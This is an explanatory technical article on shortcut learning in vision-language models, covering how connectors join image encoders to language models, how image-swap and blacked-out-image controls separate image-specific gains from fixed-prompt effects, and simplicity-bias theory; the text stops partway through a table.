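# Shortcut learning in vision-language models and the effect of training stages

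## How an image encoder is joined to a language model, and what a shortcut is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Developers usually build one from two existing networks. An image encoder turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The language model was not trained on the encoder's vectors and cannot use them directly, so a third module, the connector, converts them into vectors that the language model can take as input. The connector is usually small and is trained on images paired with text.

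The connector can be small. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, by training only a connector of about 50 million parameters. The system scored 71.4% on MMMU, a set of questions with pictures from many academic subjects. It scored 63.6% without the pictures, and guessing would give 26.4%. The real gap between the scores with and without pictures is probably somewhat wider, because the scoring program could not parse about a tenth of the answers given with pictures and replaced them with random choices. Most of the 71.4% was therefore available from the wording of the questions and the language model's own knowledge. Researchers who study shortcut learning in these models ask what a connector learns when the language model can already do much of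 the task without it.

### One picture and one question

The example here is a photograph of a green banana with the question "What colour is the banana?" *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes below for LLaVA-1.5, a well-known open model.

The encoder divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 small squares, called patches, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. Its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of peel also reflects what surrounds it. The connector maps each patch vector to a new vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the vectors this language model uses for words. The language model's own embedding table converts each token of the question directly into a vector of that length. The two sequences are then joined end to end, and the language model processes both in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors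 in Qwen 2.5 VL, a later model with the same general plan, as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, for example 0.80 for "yellow" and 0.15 for "green". The model outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next.

Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ for the tokens of the correct answer. Let $E$ be the encoder, $P_\theta$ the connector with weights $\theta$, and $f_\psi$ the language model with weights $\psi$. The connector's output is $Z = P_\theta(E(x))$, a sequence of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and the language model computes each answer token's probability from $Z$, the question and the answer tokens before it. The training loss for one example is

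$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, x, a_{<t}) = -\log p(a \mid q, x),$$

and training minimises its average over all examples. With the probabilities above, a photograph labelled "yellow" costs $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$, and the green banana costs $-\ln 0.15 \approx 1.90$. Only the answer counts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, compute the loss on the words of the reply and the marker that ends it, and leave the question out. Nothing in the formula measures whether the image contributed to the probability.

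Training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and for this it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. In many recipes the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. The connector sits on the far side of it from the loss, but the chain rule still gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

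The first factor is the change in the loss when the $k$-th image vector moves slightly. The training program computes it by working backwards from the answer through every layer of the language model. Freezing those layers stops the program from updating $\psi$, but the derivative still passes through them because they remain differentiable functions of their inputs. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an entire image encoder from scratch this way behind a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters. In such a set-up, the only feedback the trainable part gets is which changes to its output would have made the right words more probable.

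The same mechanism also works without images. Prefix tuning, an older technique, uses gradient descent to find a fixed sequence of vectors, called a soft prompt, that steers a frozen language model towards a task as a written prompt would. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe their method as prefix tuning in which the prefix depends on the image. A connector's output can therefore lower the loss by conveying what is in the image, and also by acting as a soft prompt that would be just as useful with any other image.

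### Projectors and query-based connectors

The simplest connector is a projector, which processes each patch separately. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$, so that $Z = W \cdot E(x)$. Small multilayer networks have since become common, according to the overview of connectors in *SAVERA* (2026), and the 50 million parameters that Lee and colleagues trained belong to such a network. A plain projector outputs one vector per input vector and cannot compare patches, so the language model has to do that. Some designs merge neighbouring patches first. The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), for instance, turns each two-by-two block of patches into one vector.

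A query-based connector compresses the whole picture into a fixed number of vectors. The best-known is the Q-Former, introduced in *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses 32 trained query vectors to gather information from all the patches. With one of the encoders in the paper, 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in and 32 vectors of 768 come out, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then brings the 32 vectors to the language model's width. Li and colleagues intend this bottleneck to pass on what is useful to the language model and drop the rest, but what it drops depends on the training loss. If knowing a banana's colour rarely helps reduce the loss, there is little pressure to keep colour in the 32 vectors. A projector has more room, but it can also lose information if its weights shrink the directions that carry it.

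Flamingo and MOSS-VL use a third design, which feeds image features into the language model through new cross-attention layers inside it. Connectors are also called adapters, mergers or bridges.

### Priors, grounding and shortcuts

People remember bananas as yellow, though they can also be green or brown, and *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) uses them to explain "memory colour". *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses them to explain shortcuts. When most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can learn to answer a question about a banana's colour by finding the fruit in the picture and judging its colour, or by linking the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to the answer "yellow". The second method is easier and nearly always right on that data.

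The *language prior* is what a model would predict from the text alone, without the image. It has two origins, and authors do not always say which they mean. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) applies the term to patterns that the language model memorised from its pretraining text. Earlier work on visual question answering (VQA) meant the answer statistics of the image-question dataset itself, which can be very lopsided. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the popular VQA dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

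They then asked annotators to find, for each question, a similar image with a different answer. The annotators could not do this for 22% of the questions. For example, they could not find a banana that was not yellow. Cadene and colleagues report that even after this rebalancing, a model that receives only the question gets about 44% right. A prior is useful when the photograph is too dark to make out, since "yellow" is then the best available answer, but it is a problem when the model still answers "yellow" for a clear picture of a green banana.

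*Grounding* means that the output depends on the content of the particular image supplied. A model is grounded on the banana question if its answer changes when the banana in the image changes. Grounding differs from accuracy, since a grounded model and an ungrounded one get the same score on a test where every banana is yellow. If a model does better with image vectors than without them, but equally well when the vectors come from an unrelated picture, the vectors are acting as a soft prompt and the model is not grounded.

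A *shortcut* is a rule that lowers the training loss but fails when the cue it relies on no longer goes with the right answer. In the usual reference, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the corners. Classifying by corner and classifying by shape both fit the training images perfectly, so those images gave no indication of which rule was intended. A test set drawn from the same source cannot distinguish the two rules either.

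In a vision-language model, the rule "say yellow whenever a question mentions a banana's colour" fits this definition and needs no image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes VQA models that rely on such priors "to the point of ignoring the image". Other shortcuts do use the image. Geirhos and colleagues discuss classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow stands on a beach. Such a classifier depends on the picture, so it counts as grounded in the sense used here, but it relies on the wrong part of the picture. Evidence that a model uses its images therefore rules out text-only shortcuts but not visual ones.

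*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to make networks learn simpler predictive features first, and sometimes only those. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the task of telling swans from bears. Colour is enough for most photographs but fails on polar bears, while shape would work better but requires a more complicated decision boundary. On datasets they built to test this, their networks relied on the simplest feature alone, in some cases even when the complex features predicted the label better. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data also matters, because a learner switches to a more complex feature once there is enough data for the gain in prediction to outweigh the extra complexity.

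Whether these ideas together explain why a connector neglects the image, with text as the simpler signal, is an open question. Goyal and colleagues call language "a simpler signal for learning than visual modalities", but their experiments compare accuracy on balanced and unbalanced data, not the simplicity of the two signals. Shah and colleagues define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs, but they apply the definition to synthetic data with no text. The answer may also differ between a connector attached to a frozen language model and a system in which all the weights are trained.

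### Why a hallucination is something else

A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that is false of the image, such as "the banana is yellow" when the banana is green. It may come from a shortcut, meaning a learned rule for answering without the picture, but it may also come from other faults, such as an encoder whose features do not separate green from yellow in dim light or a connector that lost the distinction. Li and colleagues list further causes of bad output from BLIP-2: inaccurate knowledge in the language model, a wrong path of reasoning, and a lack of up-to-date information about what an image shows.

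A shortcut can also produce true statements, as the "yellow" rule does for nearly every banana, so counting false statements is a poor way to measure shortcuts. Finding the stage at which the information went missing requires other tests. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites studies in which vision-language models do much worse than their own image encoders at classifying pictures and estimating depth. The encoders had the information in those cases, but the comparison cannot show whether the connector lost it or the language model failed to use it.

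### Training stages and the weights that move

The table lists the stages in their usual order, though few models go through all of them. Only query-based connectors have a representation stage, where they learn to match and describe images before the large language model is attached. In the generative stage that follows, the connector's output feeds into the language model, and training uses the loss given above. Models with a projector start with an alignment stage, which uses the same loss on image captions.

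| Stage | Image encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | trains on images, often with captions | does not exist yet | trains on text |
| Representation stage | frozen | trains | not attached |
| Generative or alignment stage | usually frozen | trains | usually frozen |
| Joint pretraining | frozen or trains | trains | trains |
| Instruction tuning | frozen or trains | usually trains | trains |
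| Preference training, reinforcement learning | varies | varies | varies |

LLaVA uses a short version of this training, with two stages. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with model answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) calls this two-stage order the usual one and says that training the connector first keeps the language model from starting its own training on image vectors unlike anything it has seen.

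Recent large models add a long joint training stage in between. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all the weights on about a trillion, then all the weights on about another trillion with longer inputs. MOSS-VL uses proportionally more tokens for alignment, with 150 billion before joint stages of 203 billion and 459 billion. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) unfreezes the weights more gradually, starting with the connector, then adding the language model, and adding the encoder only at instruction tuning.

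A training stage's name does not reliably indicate which parts of the model are trained. In *StepX-Edge* (2026), the alignment stage already trains the whole language model, with most of the encoder frozen. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) warms up the connector, then unfreezes the encoder while keeping the language model frozen. The choice of which parts to train affects how the model can learn shortcuts. When only the connector is trained, any drop in the loss must come from changes in its output vectors. When the language model is also trained, it can store the dataset's answer statistics in its own weights, even if the connector does not change.

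Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it produces, varies just as much in which weights it updates. *Read Before You Use* (2026) updates only small modules added to the language model and keeps the encoder and connector frozen. Lee and colleagues update only the connector. If one of these runs improved grounding and the other did not, the difference could be due entirely to which weights were updated, not to the reward.

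### Kinds of evidence

Analysis of the loss shows how much a connector could gain without the picture, but not how much it does gain in practice. Theoretical work studies the order in which gradient descent picks up signals, mostly in networks far simpler than a vision-language model. In an ablation, researchers train the same system with and without a given stage; comparing the results can show that the stage matters, but seldom why. Experiments with planted cues come closest to showing a shortcut directly, because the experimenter can add the cue to the data and remove it, but the setup is somewhat artificial. Timing experiments vary when images enter training, while other studies track a model through training and record when it begins to depend on the image. Tests of finished models are the most common and cover the systems people use, but a finished model has been through every stage,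 so testing it alone cannot show which stage produced the behaviour.

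## How a connector can lower its loss without reading the image

When the language model is frozen, its text-only predictions cannot change, so any shortcut must lie in the vectors $Z$ that the connector supplies. Those predictions still affect what the connector learns. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score (the number that the last layer converts into a probability) is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the question alone already gives $p = 0.98$, the derivative is only 0.02 in size, compared with nearly 1 for a token with $p$ near 0. The connector then gets little feedback for encoding what the picture shows, but this alone is not a shortcut. A connector shortcut consists of output vectors that make the right words more probable without conveying what the picture shows in any detail.

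### How much a fixed prompt can gain

The average loss with no connector output has two parts:

$$L_{\text{none}} = H(a \mid q) + D.$$

The first, the conditional entropy $H(a \mid q)$, is the lowest loss possible given the question and all the dataset's statistics but not the image. The second, $D$, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the dataset's answers and the language model's predictions, which is the extra loss from inaccurate predictions. Vectors that are the same for every image can reduce $D$, perhaps to zero, but they cannot take the loss below $H(a \mid q)$ because they carry no information about the image. With the image, the lower limit is $H(a \mid q, x)$.

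So $D$ is the most a fixed prompt can lower the loss. It is likely to be large in captioning, where the input often includes no question. A language model trained on web pages has to predict "a dog running on a beach" with no indication that a caption comes next, or that it will be short and in the present tense.

Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2023), in *Bootstrapping Vision-Language Learning with Decoupled Language Pre-training*, split the connector's task into finding the prompt that makes a frozen language model produce a given caption and mapping the image to that prompt. The first part involves no image, and they trained a separate network to do it on sentences alone. Their prompts differ from caption to caption, so they are not shortcuts. A fixed prompt is the extreme case, in which one set of vectors has to serve every caption. Jian and colleagues also point out that different prompts can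 produce the same text, which makes it hard to tell what a prompt does from its vectors alone.

### Caption style, scene type and data source

*ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), an early captioning system, joins CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to the language model GPT-2. In the version with GPT-2 frozen, the connector is a small transformer that receives the image encoding and a learned constant, which is intended partly as a fixed prompt. The constant helps to retrieve information from the image encoding, and it also "learns to adjust the fixed language model to the new data". Mokady et al. note that every caption dataset has its own style. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images, general words replace specific names, so a caption may describe one politician receiving a gift from another without naming either.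 A prompt that shifts GPT-2 from names towards such words would lower the loss on many captions, whatever the picture. The captioning scores are for the whole system and do not show how much the constant contributes.

A fixed prompt can set the length and format of answers in the same way. It can also switch off a behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a projector on answers with empty reasoning blocks, and it suppressed the frozen language model's reasoning.

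A connector can also output some vectors that are fixed and others that depend on the image. *VPGTrans* (2023) looked up the word embeddings nearest to a connector's output vectors and found that often the last vector was closest to the end-of-text token and the middle ones represented the image. The nearest word is only a rough guide to a vector's effect, since these vectors were typically about ten times as long as word embeddings.

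Constant output does not necessarily work as a prompt, either. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40% of the vectors entering the language models they studied carried no image-specific meaning and were much the same from one picture to the next. Removing these vectors did not reduce performance. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, removing one group of them, the "sink" tokens, changed the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8. LLaVA-1.5's language model had gone through instruction tuning, so it may no longer have needed a prompt for style or format.

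A connector can also lower its loss by using only a little of the image. Suppose its output $Z$ conveys "beach scene" and nothing more. The language model then gives more probability to sand, waves and umbrellas. The loss falls because many captions of beach photographs mention these things. The caption may well be true, although nothing in $Z$ reflects whether there is an umbrella. Language models can guess many details this way. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged above 95% on ordinary questions with no image content available, because they could rely on what usually occurs together. They did far worse on questions about counterintuitive images.

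Users often want the language model to fill in information that the image doesn't contain. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed their system a picture of an aeroplane with the question "who invented this?", and it named the Wright brothers. The image encoder supplied the information that the picture showed an aeroplane, and the language model supplied the history. Filling in becomes a shortcut when the language model guesses something that is plainly visible in the image.

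The third route arises when the training data come from several sources. Jian and colleagues, for instance, trained on about four million pairs from COCO, Visual Genome, Conceptual Captions and SBU. According to Mokady and colleagues, Conceptual Captions is more varied than COCO in both image and caption style. If a connector can identify the source from a photograph's appearance, it can supply a prompt that suits that source's captions. Its output then varies between images, so a check for variation alone would miss the problem, even though the vectors convey little beyond a dataset label. This route follows from the form of the loss, but the studies cited here do not measure how often connectors take it.

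Either cue can lower the loss below $H(a \mid q)$, because it carries some information about the picture. If $c$ is the cue, the lower limit becomes $H(a \mid q, c)$, which may still be far above the limit for a connector that conveys the picture's details.

### Splitting the gain

Let $x$ be the right image, $x'$ an unrelated one, and $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$ the connector's outputs for them. Write $p(a \mid q)$ for the language model's prediction with no connector output. The image-independent gain compares the wrong image with no connector output:

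$$G_{\text{ind}} = \log p(a \mid Z(x'), q) - \log p(a \mid q).$$

The image-specific gain compares the right image with the wrong one:

$$G_{\text{spec}} = \log p(a \mid Z(x), q) - \log p(a \mid Z(x'), q).$$

The two add up to the total gain from the connector, because the middle term cancels. In practice, one averages over many examples and several wrong images for each.

The losses in this table are invented.

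| Connector | No output | Wrong image | Right image | Image-independent gain | Image-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Connector A lowers the loss by 3.1 in total, and 2.5 of that, about four fifths, does not depend on the content of the image. The probability of the correct answer rises from about 0.02 to 0.22 with an unrelated image, and to 0.41 with the correct one.

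Removing the image compares only the "no output" and "right image" columns. The difference is 3.1 for both A and B, although B gets most of its gain from the picture and A gets little. It is 2.5 for C, whose output might be the same for every image. Removal takes away the picture and the prompt together, so it cannot show which of them helped. An image swap leaves a prompt in place and changes only the picture, so it can separate A from B and give C zero.

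Testing a model with a blank image is different from testing it with no image. A blank image still passes through the encoder and connector, so the language model still receives vectors. These may include whatever fixed prompt the connector has learned, and they may also be unlike anything the connector produced in training. Papers call both tests "blind", but their results are not directly comparable.

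*LookBack* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured a split of this kind by testing how well a model's confidence picks the best of 25 answers it has generated. Removing the image also changes the format of the input, so the paper added a test that swaps in a random image from the same benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5 on visual questions, picking at random gave 60.4% accuracy and picking by confidence gave 65.7%. Picking by confidence computed with the swapped image still gave 63.1%, so about half the gain remained. On image descriptions, the swap did not lower the score (73.5 with the right image, 73.6 with a random one). The model generated all the answers with the right image, so the experiment tests only the image's effect on the confidence score, not on how the model writes its answers.

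Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Commit*, use the log-probability differences themselves. They studied a diffusion model, which predicts many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. On a multiple-choice benchmark, 82.5% of the tokens they examined were more probable with the right image than with access to the image blocked. Only 58.6% were more probable with the right image than with a mismatched one, so for about two tokens in five an unrelated picture did at least as well. These percentages don't show how large the gains were, and the blocked comparison was also used to help select the tokens, which probably raises the first figure. The gains were especially large for tokens containing letters or digits, which on this benchmark were mostly the answers. An average over every token in a long caption can therefore hide a strong effect on the few words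 that depend on the picture.

### Which wrong image

The result of a swap depends on where the replacement image comes from. If the connector conveys only the data source, a wrong image from the same source leaves its prompt unchanged, so the gain counts as image-independent, but a wrong image from another source changes the prompt, so the same gain counts as image-specific. The coarse scene cue causes a similar problem. If a connector conveys only "beach scene", replacing a beach with a kitchen makes it look grounded, while replacing it with a different beach would show that the connector doesn't distinguish between beaches.

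A wrong image can also hurt performance. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that, on questions with four options, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.995 with the matched image and 0.217 with a mismatched one. The median with the mismatched image was 0.007, far below the 0.25 that guessing would give. On most questions the model was confident in a wrong answer, presumably because it was reading the wrong picture. A probability of 0.007 gives a loss of about 5.0, compared with 1.4 for a guess among four options. In such a case $G_{\text{ind}}$ can be negative and $G_{\text{spec}}$ larger than the total gain. The swap still shows that the model depends on the picture, but the two parts can no longer be read as shares of the total gain.

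*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found a milder version when it asked models to rate how concrete words are and how readily they evoke an image. Mismatched photographs generally led to larger errors than a white image or no image, but the comparison with random noise was mixed. Running more than one control is therefore safer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports separate accuracy drops for shuffled and blank images, and also counts the questions a model gets wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one.

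### Frozen and its blacked-out images

Another way to avoid misleading pictures is to train a second system without any pictures. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did this in 2021 with Frozen, which pairs a trained image encoder with a frozen language model. The encoder turned each picture into a single vector, and a linear layer converted this vector into two vectors of the language model's width. They trained the encoder and the linear layer on the captions in Conceptual Captions for about one pass.

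The control run trained the same encoder on the same captions, but with every image blacked out. Because the input was always the same, the output was too, so training could only find the best constant pair of vectors. The paper notes that this "amounts to prefix tuning". The control therefore estimates how much a fixed prompt can lower the loss.

They then tested both systems on visual questions, sometimes with a few worked examples in the prompt. VQAv2 is the rebalanced dataset of everyday questions, and OKVQA contains questions that need outside knowledge. In Fast-VQA, the prompt gives objects nonsense names such as "dax", and the question uses those names.

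| Test | Trained with images | Trained with blacked-out images |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, no examples | 29.5 | 26.2 |
| VQAv2, four examples | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| VQAv2, with VQAv2 questions added to training | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| OKVQA, no examples | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| OKVQA, with VQAv2 questions added to training | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| Fast-VQA, five examples | 7.9 | 0.4 |

On VQAv2 without examples, the control recovered 26.2 of Frozen's 29.5 points, or 89% of the score. The share was 87% with four examples and 81% with added VQAv2 training. Images added only 3.3 points in the test without examples, so the 29.5 alone would make the image encoder's contribution look much larger than it was. The control recovered less on OKVQA and almost nothing on Fast-VQA, where the answer depends on linking a new word to a picture, so the share depends heavily on the test.

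The 89% is also a share of the total score, not of the gain. The language model would earn some of the 26.2 points without any extra vectors, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. The effect of adding VQAv2 questions to training is easier to interpret because there are scores from before and after. Adding them raised the system with images by 18.9 points and the control by 12.9. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore available without images, through a prompt that could convey little more than the form of the answers and which ones are common.

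Because the control is a separate network, it shows what a fixed prompt could achieve, but not how the network trained on images gets its score. That network might do better or worse than 26.2 if given the wrong images. An image swap tests the trained network itself, but the wrong image can interfere with the result.

### When the language model trains too

Once training also updates the language model, its text-only predictions can improve, which reduces $D$ without help from the connector. Studies of instruction tuning have measured gains of this kind. The total improvement then has a third part. With $\psi_0$ for the language model's weights before this training and $\psi$ for those after it, the improvement in loss is

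$$[L_{\text{none}}(\psi_0) - L_{\text{none}}(\psi)] + [L_{\text{none}}(\psi) - L_{\text{wrong}}] + [L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}}],$$

where $L_{\text{wrong}}$ and $L_{\text{right}}$ are the losses of the trained system with the wrong and the right image. The new first term is what the language model has learned from text alone.

To continue the invented example, suppose this training lowers the text-only loss from 4.0 to 1.6, the loss with a wrong image to 1.4 and the loss with the right image to 0.8. The three parts are then 2.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Removing the image from the finished model raises the loss by 0.8, and three quarters of that is image-specific. For connector A, with the language model frozen, the share was about a fifth. The image contributes 0.6 in both cases, and the share is higher here only because the language model now provides most of the loss reduction that used to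 come from the fixed prompt.

The results of Mokady and colleagues are consistent with such a transfer. They scored captions on COCO with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. With GPT-2 frozen, a simple multilayer connector scored 92.4 and the transformer with the learned constant scored 113.1. When they trained GPT-2 as well, the two connectors scored 108.4 and 109.8, so the choice of connector made little difference. One explanation is that GPT-2 could then learn the caption style itself. But the transformer may also extract more from the image encoding, and these scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

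Training the language model can also damage what it already knew. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried a version of Frozen that also trained the language model on the captions. It scored 24.0 on VQAv2 without examples, below the 26.2 of a control that had never seen an image. They attribute the lower score to the small amount of captioned data compared with the language model's original training text. Text-only performance can therefore rise or fall during such a stage, so separating the gain due to images from the gain due to text requires a new text-only measurement each time the language model's weights change.

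## Theory of why simple signals are learned first

A connector can lower its loss by providing a fixed prompt, passing on a coarse cue or conveying what the picture shows, and it can eventually learn all three. The order matters because whatever gradient descent learns early shrinks the error that drives later learning. Theorists have worked out parts of this order, but mostly for small networks that start from random weights, so their results must be applied with care to a connector attached to a trained language model.

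### One network, two features

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could set the complexity of each feature. A linear feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, and a classifier needs a piecewise-linear function with four pieces to separate them. In one dataset, each example has 50 features, one linear and 49 five-slab, and every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own.

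To see what a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature between examples, so that its values stayed realistic but no longer matched the label. They then measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the linear feature gave 0.50, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once gave 1.00 and hardly changed the network's output scores. The result was the same with 249 slab features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy on the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

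They repeated the test with pictures, placing a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. GoogLeNet, one of their four networks, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. When trained on the stacked pictures, all four networks used the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their output.

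The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature ambiguous for a tenth of the examples, which limits any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy, and paired it with 7-slab features that always predict the correct label. The networks scored between 94% and 95% on new data. Shuffling the slab features left that score unchanged, while shuffling the linear feature reduced it to 50%. Accuracy on the training examples was 98% or more, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous cases instead of using the slab features to classify them.

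Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. The weights on the linear feature grow large, while those on the slab feature barely move from their starting values. This is probably because a symmetric 3-slab feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so its average value is the same for both classes, and a small change to a weight on it does little to separate them. The linear feature separates the classes from the first step, and once it has, little error is left to move the slab weights.

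A wide search over learning rates and other settings did not make the networks use the slabs in the noisy case. Shah and colleagues say this does not rule out a fix through another variant of gradient descent. They only conjecture that the result holds for natural data, where features rarely come in such clean pairs.

### When a complex rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples whose inputs they already have. You could send a prediction rule, then the corrections where the rule is unsure or wrong. The total length in bits is

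$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the rule $p$ and $\ell(p)$ is its average loss per label. The description is a one-off cost, while the corrections grow with the data, which is why a complex rule wins only once there are enough examples.

In one of their experiments, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's shape always gives the right label, and its colour agrees with the label 75% of the time. Correcting the colour rule's errors therefore takes 0.811 bits per label. Suppose, using invented figures, that the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000.

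| Examples | No rule | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 2,000 |

With 100 examples, describing either rule takes more bits than the rule saves. The colour rule gives a net saving from about 265 examples, and the shape rule overtakes it at $1{,}950 / 0.811$, or about 2,400. If colour were right 99% of the time, it would leave only 0.081 bits per label to encode, and shape would not overtake it until about 24,000 examples. Shortcuts that are nearly always right, such as "bananas are yellow", are therefore the hardest to displace.

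To estimate $L(p)$ for a real network, Marty and colleagues train it on one feature alone with larger and larger datasets, and add up the extra loss on new examples until it has learned the feature. They then train networks on all the features together and look for the dataset size at which reliance moves from one feature to the other. Predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976 across their settings, although the real networks switched gradually rather than at a single point. In practice, a feature counts as hard to describe here if this kind of network learns it slowly. The experiment therefore shows that learning speeds measured separately predict which feature a network will rely on when both are present, but it does not explain why one feature is slower to learn. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

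This account can be reconciled with the noisy case of Shah and colleagues. Their ambiguous linear feature leaves one bit of uncertainty on a tenth of the examples, an average of 0.1 bits per example. The slab rule is then worth adopting only if its extra description length is less than 0.1 bits per training example. Their networks may have had too few examples to meet this condition, in which case more data would have changed the outcome. They had enough data to learn the slabs alone, but that requires less data.

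More data does not always help, though. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues made the digit's shape match the label only 85% of the time and added a strip of pixels that identified which of two sources an image came from. The source determined how colour related to the label, so a network that memorised the 100 possible strips could do better than one that read the digit. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data used shape, but those trained on more data used the strips, which would fail on images from a new source. A connector that recognises which dataset a photograph comes from and adjusts its prompt accordingly would be using the same kind of shortcut. On this account, the shortcut would appear as training data increases.

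### Two inputs, with one learned first

Compression arguments predict which rule a network should end up with for a given amount of data. Theorists use deep linear networks to study how long a network spends learning to use one input before it starts on another. These networks only multiply their inputs by several weights in succession. They can therefore compute only a weighted sum, but their training is nonlinear because each weight's gradient depends on the other weights.

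Take two inputs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, each a single number with mean zero, and a target $y$. Each input has its own two layers, and the network adds the results at the end, an arrangement called late fusion:

$$\hat{y} = a_1 a_2\, x_A + b_1 b_2\, x_B.$$

Training reduces half the average squared error, and all four weights start at the same small value $u_0$. Let $c_A$ be the average of $x_A y$ and $c_B$ the average of $x_B y$, and let $c_A$ be the larger. While the predictions are still near zero, the gradient of $a_1$ is $a_2 c_A$ and that of $a_2$ is $a_1 c_A$. The two weights raise each other, so they grow as $u_0 e^{c_A t}$ and reach a size near 1 at about

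$$t_A = \frac{\ln(1/u_0)}{c_A}.$$

The weights for $x_B$ grow more slowly, and at $t_A$ they are still small. The network then uses only $x_A$, and theorists call this stretch the unimodal phase. Learning $x_A$ also changes what is left for $x_B$. If the inputs are correlated, $x_A$ already predicts part of what $x_B$ could have predicted, and the correlation of $x_B$ with the remaining error is

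$$c_{B|A} = c_B - \frac{c_A}{\sigma_A^2}\,\mathrm{cov}(x_A, x_B),$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of $x_A$. From $t_A$ onwards the weights for $x_B$ grow at this rate. Allowing for the growth they have already had, the ratio of the two learning times is

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{c_A - c_B}{c_{B|A}}.$$

Let $y = x_A + x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ have variances of 4 and 1, and both weights start at 0.01. The table shows the effect of correlation between the inputs.

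| Correlation | $c_A$ | $c_B$ | $c_{B\mid A}$ | $t_A$ | $t_B$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
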